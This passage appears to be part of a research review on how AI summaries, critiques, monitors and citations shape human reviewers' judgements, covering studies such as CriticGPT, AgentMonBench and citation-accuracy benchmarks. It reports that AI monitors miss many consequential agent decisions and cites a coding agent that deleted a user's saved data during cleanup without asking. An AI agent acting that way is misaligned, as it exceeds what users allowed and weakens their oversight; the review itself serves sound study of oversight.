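*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) provides data that come close to measuring this extra pull. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI tool showed its confidence that each finding was present, and added a red triangle when the confidence reached 60%. As evidence, 59% and 60% are almost the same. At the threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among the 11 radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, and by 11 points among the eight who recorded their own diagnoses first. Those eight rarely changed their diagnoses after seeing the output, so their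 jump probably reflects differences between the findings, and the remaining 13 points are a rough estimate of the triangle's pull.

Seeing the AI's flag first affected radiologists' diagnoses less when the finding was critical. When the AI flagged a finding that did not need urgent care, 76% of diagnoses agreed with it if the radiologists saw the flag first and 65% if they judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

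The most direct test of order effects with AI summaries comes from web search. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary held attitudes closer to the view it stressed than people who saw none, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Placing the summary at the top rather than in the middle shifted attitudes further, by 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms, though only the shift for harms was significant when tested separately. Placement had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

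Anchoring could explain the effect of position, but people may also just have skipped more of the summaries in the middle of the page. The experiment measured opinions, which have no right or wrong answers, so it can't show how many wrong decisions a summary at the top would cause.

### Stopping at a good enough answer

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in 1956 as a theoretical concept. People who satisfice search until they find an option that meets their minimum standard and take it without comparing every alternative. The cost-benefit account of checking applies much the same idea to AI answers.

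The social psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to surveys. In 1987, Krosnick and Duane Alwin reported an experiment in which people chose the most important qualities for a child to have from a list of 13, shown to different people in different orders. People chose a quality more often when it appeared near the top. Krosnick later argued that people satisfice more when a question is hard, when they are less able to answer it and when they care less about the answer. All three conditions apply to a tired reviewer with an unfamiliar change at the end of a long queue.

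If reviewers stop early because more effort doesn't seem worthwhile, they should look harder when a mistake matters more. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested this with 52 people who diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of computer-generated creatures. Each person judged 40 images alone, then again with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, had to be right more often to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening.

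The group with higher stakes took longer over each image once it had the AI's advice, but it accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses and was no more accurate overall. When participants had answered correctly before seeing the AI's advice and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .054). People who took longer were much more likely to keep a right answer when stakes were low, but the extra time made practically no difference when stakes were high.

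Johnson suggests that people found their own judgements hard to verify and deferred to the AI under pressure. The images offered nothing easy to check, such as a passage to look up, so added motivation could do little to help people catch errors. If so, making reviewers answerable for mistakes would help an employer less unless the mistakes were also easier to find. The evidence is thin because the groups had 24 and 28 people and judged images rather than summaries. Both groups also rated the diagnoses as highly important, so the framing may not have changed how much they cared.

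### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists have long known of a related error called satisfaction of search, in which a reader who finds one abnormality on an X-ray becomes more likely to miss another. In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added artificial lung nodules to chest X-rays that already showed another abnormality. Readers were worse at detecting the original abnormality when a nodule was present.

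Later studies found that readers usually kept searching after finding one abnormality. The name suggests satisficing, in which readers stop once they have found something, but stopping early can't be the whole explanation. The first abnormality may take up their attention or make them look mainly for more of the same kind.

Suppose the summary of the payment change mentions a missing test, and the reviewer confirms that it is missing and asks for it. If satisfaction of search carries over from X-rays to code, this reviewer is less likely to notice the missing check on double charges than one who had found nothing. The original evidence comes from images, where a reader glances at the whole film before searching it. Reading files in sequence could make the effect stronger or weaker.

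### Three tests for one summary

An experimenter could test what the "low risk" summary does to reviewers by changing one feature of it at a time.

| Mechanism | What to change | Result if the mechanism is at work | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Rewrite the same claims in clumsy prose | Fewer reviewers approve | Short statements in different colours |
| Anchoring | Show "low risk" after reviewers have rated the diff | Reviewers rate the risk higher | Flags on X-rays, summaries on search pages |
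| Satisficing | Raise the cost of a mistake, or make checking cheaper | Reviewers open more files | Simulated X-rays with higher stakes |

The results of these tests can have more than one explanation. Clumsy prose may make reviewers doubt the author, which is a reasonable inference and not an effect of reading difficulty. An order effect can come from satisficing rather than anchoring, since Krosnick and Alwin's respondents favoured whatever came first without any number or verdict to anchor them. An experimenter could separate anchoring from satisficing by making every reviewer open all seven files before deciding. If reviewers still rated the risk lower when "low risk" came first, the label must be affecting how they judge the files and not just how much they look at.

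More than one mechanism can affect the same review. A reviewer might believe the label because the summary is well written, use it as a starting point when judging the payment code, and stop after two files because nothing has contradicted it.

### Summaries that change the slant

A summary can also mislead a reader without these weaknesses if it gives a different impression from the source. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that AI summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 26% of cases and gave noticeably more weight to the text's opening than to its middle in 10%.

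An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives more detail. The researchers used an AI model to classify 1,000 news interviews, 1,000 Amazon reviews and a summary of each as positive, negative or neutral. Most changes in sentiment were to or from neutral, and the most common change in the Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. The summaries turned a negative review into a positive one in only 1.4–2.2% of cases, depending on the model.

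To test how such changes affect shoppers, the researchers had 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so the 32-point gap shows what a badly slanted summary can do but is little evidence of a typical summary's effect. Most of the models were also small, and the largest commercial one was GPT-3.5.

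A slanted summary can shift readers' opinions even if every fact in it is right. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. They read either Wikipedia's summaries or accurate summaries by GPT-4o, then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

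| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant requested | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant requested | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The summaries GPT-4o wrote without instructions to take a side moved opinions half as far as those it was told to write from a liberal perspective. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on readers who were already conservative. Wikipedia served as a comparison but isn't a neutral standard, so the experiment can't establish whether its account or GPT-4o's was fairer.

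The study's senior author, Daniel Karell, called the effects modest in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, but said they could compound for someone who often asks chatbots for facts. In PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Karell attributes the effect to the events being little known and says he would expect none for the attacks of September 11, 2001. Xu and colleagues similarly found that summaries stressing benefits influenced people more when they knew less about the issue, but summaries stressing harms showed no such pattern for attitudes.

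A reviewer usually knows the general subject well but is seeing the particular contract or code change for the first time. By Karell's reasoning, a summary therefore has plenty of room to shape the reviewer's view of that case. A 0.1-point shift on a five-point scale would rarely change a clear decision, but it could tip a close one. If one model wrote every summary, it would tip the close decisions in the same direction.

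### Hard-to-read text and forced pauses

Making summaries harder to read would slow reviewers down and probably wouldn't help them catch more errors. In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer and two colleagues seemed to show that people are less critical when reading is easy. They gave 40 Princeton students three short problems with tempting wrong answers. Of the students who read them in an ordinary font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a faint, small one. But in 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled 17 experiments of this kind with more than 7,000 participants and found that the font made virtually no difference.

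Forced pauses have better support. In experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason (*Adjust for Trust*, 2026), people answered a question, saw an AI's answer and then decided whether to switch. Forcing a pause when people's trust in the AI was high reduced overreliance but not underreliance. Pauses also add time to every item where the system applies them, including the ones the AI got right.

### Judging first

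A reviewer can avoid starting from the AI's verdict by reaching their own before seeing it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think: a 30-second wait before the AI's suggestion appeared, and a button people had to click to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. The figures below are for picking the ingredient and pool the three methods, which did not differ significantly.

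| | No AI | AI's suggestion and explanation at once | One of the three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The methods helped people catch more of the AI's errors, though people without any AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, judging by the overall figures and the AI's 25% error rate. Participants did best on the questions the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least, which gives a company a reason to drop the methods that work. The methods helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

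The radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues mostly ignored the AI once they had given their own answers. The eight who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, which was 5% of the answers that disagreed with its flags. They called the AI useful on 17% of the images, compared with 36% for those who saw its output from the start. Among findings on which experts tend to agree, those who judged first were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%). The AI alone was more accurate than either group, so those who judged first would have been more accurate had they always followed it.

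Judging first doesn't remove overreliance either. Everyone in the experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason, including practising doctors making diagnoses, answered before seeing the AI's advice. The doctors still accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, and 8% when their trust was lower.

Time is the larger problem for summaries. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant difference in time between the two groups, which both averaged about 190 seconds per image. But both groups had to examine the X-ray, so the AI's output didn't replace any of that work. A summary saves time only if the reviewer skips some of the source, and a reviewer who judges first has to read all of it. In the break-even example, working from the summary saves 40 of the 60 minutes that a full reading takes. Judging first takes the full 60 minutes plus at least 5 for the summary, so it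 is slower than having no summary. The summary then serves as a second opinion, which may be worth the extra time.

A reviewer could commit only to an expected risk level, which might take two minutes with the title and the list of changed files. The reviewer of the payment change would probably have written a level above "low", because the code handles money. This would keep 38 of the 40 minutes. However, a guess based on a file list could itself become an anchor, and neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Fogliato and colleagues tested such a brief commitment.

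Another option is for reviewers to judge a random tenth of the items before reading the summary. Nine reviews out of ten would each save 40 minutes and the tenth would take 5 minutes longer, for an average saving of 35.5 minutes. On the sampled items, reviewers would see whether the summary left out anything that had mattered to their decision. Serious omissions would take a long time to show up, though. If 2% of items have a serious flaw, 500 reviews would include about one flawed item that a reviewer had judged first.

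## Critiques and pointers to what needs checking

A critique tells the reviewer where the work may be wrong instead of shortening it. If a critique warns a manager about the renewal clause in the supply contract, the manager can open page 41, read the clause and decide whether the warning is right. Highlighting, which sped up the law students' reading, also points to a place in the source but gives no reason for checking it.

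A critic can invent a flaw or miss a real one. If it wrongly claims that page 12 removes the liability limit, the manager reads page 12 and loses a few minutes. If it misses the renewal clause, the manager has no prompt to check page 41, and a tidy list of minor points may make the contract look thoroughly checked. After enough false alarms, the manager may also stop following up correct warnings.

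One critique can contain both errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that checked a function with a planted bug in how it estimates values between known points. In all five runs, the reviewer questioned whether the data were sorted and declared the function correct.

### OpenAI's experiments with critics

The case for critiques is that checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries. People read a question-specific summary of a passage and listed every flaw they could find. In half of the conditions, they also saw up to eight critiques written by a language model, which they could adopt or ignore.

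With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws. The largest increase was in finding missing content, which is hard to notice without help. When the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, people found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without.

The people who wrote these misleading summaries also judged whether the other reported flaws were real. They accepted 71% of the flaws reported by people with critiques and 73% of those reported by people without them. But people with critiques reported more flaws, so invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The critiques did not save people time.

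McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of that code, and CriticGPT learned from these rankings. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

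Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They deleted some of its invented bugs and trivial complaints but kept others, so their critiques contained fewer of these than CriticGPT's but more than those of contractors working alone.

McAleese and colleagues also found that a longer critique is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. They built a search method that could favour longer or shorter critiques, but did not know which balance would help reviewers most.

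CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had marked as flawless. When it flagged a problem, a person checked it, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters checked answers marked as flawless without critiques, they lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. Part of the difference comes from CriticGPT selecting which answers to recheck, which is useful in itself. But people did not confirm a problem that serious in about three-quarters of the cases it flagged.

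### Reviewers who start from a critique

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment in which 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems. Some reviews started from scratch and some from a ChatGPT review. Others started from a review that the researchers wrote themselves, listing every planted problem, and presented as the AI's work.

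| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually all |
| All problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers working alone found half of them. If developers given ChatGPT's reviews had also found half of the problems it missed, the combined reviews would have contained about 71%, but they contained 50%. The problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder, but developers with its review also tended to comment on the lines it had flagged. The extra problems they reported were mostly minor. One of the problems ChatGPT missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

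With only 24 reviews in each condition, the differences in time could be due to chance, but there is no sign of time saved. Even a complete and correct list took time to read and check. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished theirs, which adds time but avoids influencing the person's own search.

A shared critique may also make reviewers' opinions more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper from the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Anchoring on the critique would produce this pattern, but four people are too few to establish that it happened.

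Noticing an error does not always change a reviewer's decision. The experts in *EduPanel* (2026) checked an AI system that scores teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors planted in its output and 10% of its correct outputs, but revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, hardly more than the 17% for correct outputs.

AI reviewers sometimes approve work whose flaws they have described. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong code fixes. Of the reviews that approved a wrong fix, 163 named a specific concern about what the code did, 21 only hedged and 106 raised no concern. At one setting, the Haiku model approved 28 wrong fixes and named the actual defect in 16 of them. A person who read its comments as well as its verdicts might have caught those 16.

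### What AI critics miss

AI critics seem weakest at noticing missing content. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied changes to the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work in a project. Missing content accounted for 24.6% of human reviewers' comments and 5.4% of AI reviewers'. Formatting accounted for 2.8% of human reviewers' comments and 19.0% of AI reviewers'.

The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and counted how many of 1,912 valid human concerns they raised. The best raised 3.9%, and all three together raised 6.9%. This count includes only concerns that people had noticed, so it leaves out any other valid points the AI reviewers made. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where scientists judged AI reviews of papers from *Nature* journals, some of the AI's points were major issues that no human reviewer had raised.

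Instruction files are also an unusually hard case, because no test can show whether a rule belongs in them. By contrast, Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a search loop that stops at the wrong point, in every run of the *Quality Gate* experiments.

### Pointing to items and evidence

An AI system can also point to whole items that need a person's attention. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from AI answers. An AI checker judged up to 50 times whether each sentence was accurate, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. People judged only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower.

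The checker alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and people alone, by majority vote, on 80.6%. Having people review only the 15% of sentences on which the checker was less confident raised accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they also saw the evidence the checker had collected. By the published figures, those sentences contained about 47% of the checker's errors. The other 53%, around 125 sentences, went unreviewed because the checker had labeled them with confidence.

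On the 280 doubtful sentences, individual raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence did better than unaided raters where the checker was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy further where it was right, but raters then did worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. After the raters had gained practice, evidence no longer helped, and showing the checker's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

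A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a similar risk in a safety task. Its 416 participants worked alone, with a model's candidate answers, or with a model that split the task into parts and filled in most of them. People working alone missed 10.3% of the detailed plans that would have led an agent to do something unsafe, compared with 18.8% for people given candidate answers and 15.1% for people with the task split up. People with assistance were better at recognizing safe plans. The comparison was not randomized, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

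### Finding the decisions a user should verify

When an agent works for hours, the user may need to look at only a few of its decisions, but has to know which ones. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well AI monitors pick out these decisions in software work and locate the evidence. It has three parts with 100 cases each.

- SpecGAP covers choices that the instructions leave open. The researchers delete requirements, usually four or five, from a task document and leave the code unchanged. The monitor has to find the behaviour that the document no longer mentions, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
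- SilentSwap covers departures from the instructions. The researchers alter five documented behaviours in the code while its existing tests still pass. In one example, a program that should count only exact matches also accepts similar answers. For each change, they write an extra test that the original code passes and the altered code fails, which proves that the change is real. The monitor never sees these tests.
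- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The monitor sees the session up to that objection and has to name the decision that the user should have been asked about.

The researchers also built an evidence graph to help monitors navigate long material. A program cuts the code or session into small pieces, records where each came from, and groups pieces that belong to one activity. In code, a group holds a condition, an operation and its result. In a session, it holds the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply. Links connect related groups, such as a function and the code that calls it. For code, the program shows the monitor the groups relevant to the task document, along with the original lines. The program builds the graph without a language model, so this step can't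 add invented text, but it can leave out something relevant.

The scores below run from 0 to 1 and show each model's result without the graph and then with it.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identify the deleted requirements (F-score) | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.53 |
| SilentSwap: locate the altered lines | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.56 → 0.71 |
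| FeedbackTrace: name the right decision | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.52 |

The graph helped most with locating changes. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol found far more of the altered lines but described the changes no more accurately. In every failure checked from three models on FeedbackTrace, the model had all the relevant evidence in view, so it had failed to recognize the evidence's importance.

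The monitors ran with extended reasoning off or set low, so they might do better with stronger settings. But their instructions specified that each SilentSwap case contained exactly five changes and that each FeedbackTrace case contained a decision to find, which a monitor in real use wouldn't know. The benchmark also doesn't test whether users who receive the flags make better decisions.

In a separate test without the hint, three models saw 50 cases per part that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the FeedbackTrace cases that contained such a decision and 16% of those that did not. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84% respectively, so it caught nearly all the relevant cases by flagging almost every case.

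### Reading only the flags

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, 5 of which are consequential, and a monitor flags 10 decisions, including 3 of the 5. Its precision is 30% and its recall 60%. At 6 minutes per decision, reviewing all 100 takes ten hours and reviewing only the flagged ones takes one. Reviewing only the flagged decisions therefore saves nine hours, worth $900 at $100 an hour, but misses two consequential decisions. If a full review would have caught all five, the shorter review loses money once each miss costs more than $450.

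This monitor raises false alarms on 7 of the 95 harmless decisions, or 7%, while the lowest rate in the AgentMonBench test was 12%. The next table applies the FeedbackTrace rates to the same 100 decisions. Those rates describe whole sessions, so they are only a rough guide to single decisions.

| Monitor | Decisions flagged | Consequential ones caught, of 5 | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10 | 3 | 90% |
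| GLM-5.3 with the graph | 18 | 2.7 | 82% |
| Kimi K3 with the graph | 31 | 2.9 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph | 85 | 4.7 | 15% |

A more sensitive setting can still be worth the extra reading. If the example monitor flagged 30 decisions and caught 4 of the 5, checking the 20 additional flags would take two hours, or $200. That pays off if missing a consequential decision costs more than $200.

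The reviewer could also sample the decisions the monitor did not flag. In the example, 2 of the 90 unflagged decisions are consequential, so a random sample of ten has a 21% chance of including at least one. To find one the monitor missed, the reviewer would have to read about 30 unflagged decisions on average, which takes three hours.

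## Citations that link a summary to its source

A span-grounded citation links a claim in a summary to the exact passage that should support it. If the manager's summary gave the notice period for stopping renewal as 60 days, clicking the citation would open page 41 of the supply contract, where the period is 120 days. Unlike a critique, the citation contains no judgement about whether the claim is right. The reviewer doesn't have to search for the passage but still has to read it.

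### How systems make the links

The simplest method is to write the summary first and then look for support in the source. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) does this for medical notes with a chain of prompts to GPT-4. The model writes a summary, splits it into small claims and matches the claims with passages in the note. When a reader points at a claim, the matching passage is highlighted in the note beside it. A claim with no match stays unhighlighted, which suggests that the model may have invented it.

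The model doesn't use these links when it writes the summary, so a link may not lead to the text that the model drew on. Medical experts checked 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct and 12 wrong. The other 18 were slightly off, such as a link from "sore throat and cough" to a diagnosis that often, but not always, involves both.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order.

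1. The model copies out the source passages worth including. A program searches the source for each one and drops any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the summary.
3. The model writes each sentence from its group of passages, which become that sentence's citations.

Every citation leads to real text, but the model can still add details the cited text doesn't support. Human annotators found that the cited passages fully supported 80% of the sentences in summaries of news articles and 94% of those in answers to questions. When the model instead cited whole documents as it wrote, the figures were 89% and 88%. A whole document contains more text that could support a sentence, but the reader has to find it. When a short citation supported only part of a sentence, the missing detail was usually in the same source sentence or the next one.

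*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a different method that suits sources that are already tables or databases. The model writes the name of a data field wherever the text needs a value, and a program then fills in the value. The model therefore can't mistype a number, though it can choose the wrong field. In tests on basketball statistics, more than 99% of the references were right. A simple program that searched for matching values after the text was complete got only 35–46% right, presumably because the same number turns up in several fields.

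| Method | What a program can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Write first, then find support | The passage exists, if the program searches the source for it | The passage is off the point or contradicts the claim |
| Select passages, then write | The passage exists and the model had it in view when writing | The sentence adds to the passage or distorts it |
| Refer to data fields | The value matches the field | The model picks the wrong field or writes something false around the value |

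None of the methods guarantees that the passage supports the claim. Deciding that takes a judgement by a person or another AI system.

### Citation precision and recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well a text cites its sources. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them. Two citations that each support half of a claim both count toward precision if together they support all of it.

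| Claim in the summary | Citation | Does the passage support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The contract runs for three years | Page 2 | Yes |
| The price stays fixed for the first year | Page 5 | Yes |
| The buyer must give 60 days' notice to prevent renewal | Page 41 | No, page 41 requires 120 |
| The supplier's liability stops at the fees paid | None | |

Citations support two of the four claims, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their claims, so precision is 67%. The liability claim lowers recall even though it is true, because the reader has nothing to check it against.

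In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines and had people check the citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. This is probably because some engines copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

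Newer systems mostly do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects results for AI agents that search the web and write long reports. In a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks, the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a 2026 benchmark built from real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. One system reached about 85% on both precision and recall, and most of its errors were unsupported inferences and inaccurate paraphrases. Its citations led to real sources, so checking that the sources exist would not have caught these errors.

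Scores also depend on how strictly the judge defines support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training such agents, uses an AI judge that accepts a citation if the passage supports some key points of the statement. By that rule, page 41 would probably count as support for the claim about 60 days' notice, because it does say that the contract renews unless the buyer objects.

### Checking with links

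Shorter citations are faster to check. Annotators took 22 seconds to judge whether the citations from Slobodkin and colleagues' method fully supported a summary text, compared with 47 seconds when the citations were whole documents. For answers to questions, the times were 35 and 59 seconds. The annotators only had to compare the text with what it cited, and the test did not measure how many errors they missed.

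Kambhamettu and colleagues had twenty people, many of them from a hospital's patient advisory council, answer questions about medical notes with the help of AI summaries. Half of the summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, and the questions on those summaries covered what GPT-4 got wrong. With links from the summary to the notes, people answered 70% of these questions correctly in an average of 1.8 minutes. Without links, they answered 12.5% correctly in 2.9 minutes, yet they were about as confident. When the summaries were accurate, people answered 90% correctly with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

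In the SymGen experiment, sixty people judged whether reports of basketball games matched the statistics. People who could point at a number to see where it came from decided 20% sooner, but they were no more likely to notice an error. Each faulty report contained one wrong number, close to the right one, which the researchers had created by linking a reference to the wrong field.

The difference probably lies in the tasks. A question about a patient's medication directs the reader to the claim that matters, and the reader can then check it through the link. A game report has dozens of numbers, and the reader has to decide which ones to doubt without help from the links, which all look the same.

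In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people answers that an AI had extracted from popular-science articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against linked passages (the three paragraphs that best matched the answer), and the third against an AI's explanation of the answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

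| Support | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 91% | 74% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 s | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 98% | 40% |

The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time without a measurable loss in overall accuracy (83%, compared with 86% for the full article). The explanations saved more time, but people who read them missed most of the errors. For answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full article appeared to do better than people with the paragraphs, although the difference was not quite significant (p = .08). Three paragraphs may not contain all the facts needed to check such an answer.

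Citations can also link a claim to the calculation behind it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for website data. A reader who points at "31.3% of users abandon their sessions" sees which visitors the system counted and which two percentages it subtracted. In one experiment, people rated false claims as less accurate when they had these citations than when they had program code or nothing. But the system had already found the errors and marked them in red, so the result may be due more to the automatic check than to the citations.

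### How often people follow links

These benefits depend on people opening the links, and outside experiments they seldom do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search, such as questions, so the summaries may not have caused all of that gap.

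In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. This task is closer to review than looking up a fact on Google, where a person may not care much whether the answer is right. The students clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates for any of the chatbots. Most of their satisfaction ratings were still above 4 out of 5.

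| Setting | What counts as following a link | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI summary (Pew Research Center) | Clicking a link in the summary | 1% |
| Judging chatbot answers (Ouyang and Narechania) | Clicking a reference | 12% at most |
| Answering factual questions with an AI (Kim and colleagues) | Opening a linked page | About 25% |
| Checking claims with the evidence in the same window (Warren and colleagues) | Opening all the evidence | 55–83% |

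The rates are higher when the evidence is closer to the summary and more necessary for the task. The settings differ in too many other ways to tell how much each factor matters, but the table gives a reason to put the source beside the summary, as *Traceable Text* does, instead of on a linked page.

Opening web pages doesn't ensure that people check an answer well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using chatbots to find information, the number of other web pages participants opened did not predict how accurate they were. Some participants did no checking, and others asked the same chatbot to confirm its own answer.

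### Trust in citations that nobody opens

Citations can make a text more convincing to people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some five. For part of the group, the citations were links taken at random from answers to other people's questions.

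Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, and when they had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer with no citations (7.55 and 7.73 on average).

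The citations were bare numerals, such as [1], and the web address appeared only when someone hovered over the numeral. People did this for 10% of the answers with citations. For the other 90%, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one, so the numeral alone must have been enough to raise trust. People who checked citations trusted the answers less, but this may be because doubtful people check more.

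Law and colleagues found something similar with program code. When all the claims were correct, people rated them 0.93 on a scale from −3 to 3 if they saw no support, 2.55 with citations and 2.44 with code. More than half of those who saw the code were beginner programmers or had never programmed, so many were probably reassured by code they could not check.

A summary with twenty citations may therefore discourage reviewers from checking the sources, even though citations are meant to make checking easier. To benefit from the links, an employer has to decide how many reviewers should open and get them to do it.

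### The arithmetic of spot-checks

Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, 2 of them false, and the reviewer checks *n* claims at random. The chance that all the checked claims are true is the number of ways to choose *n* claims from the 18 true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *n* from all 20. This simplifies to:

chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (20 − n)(19 − n) / 380

With five checks, it is 1 − (15 × 14) / 380, or about 45%.

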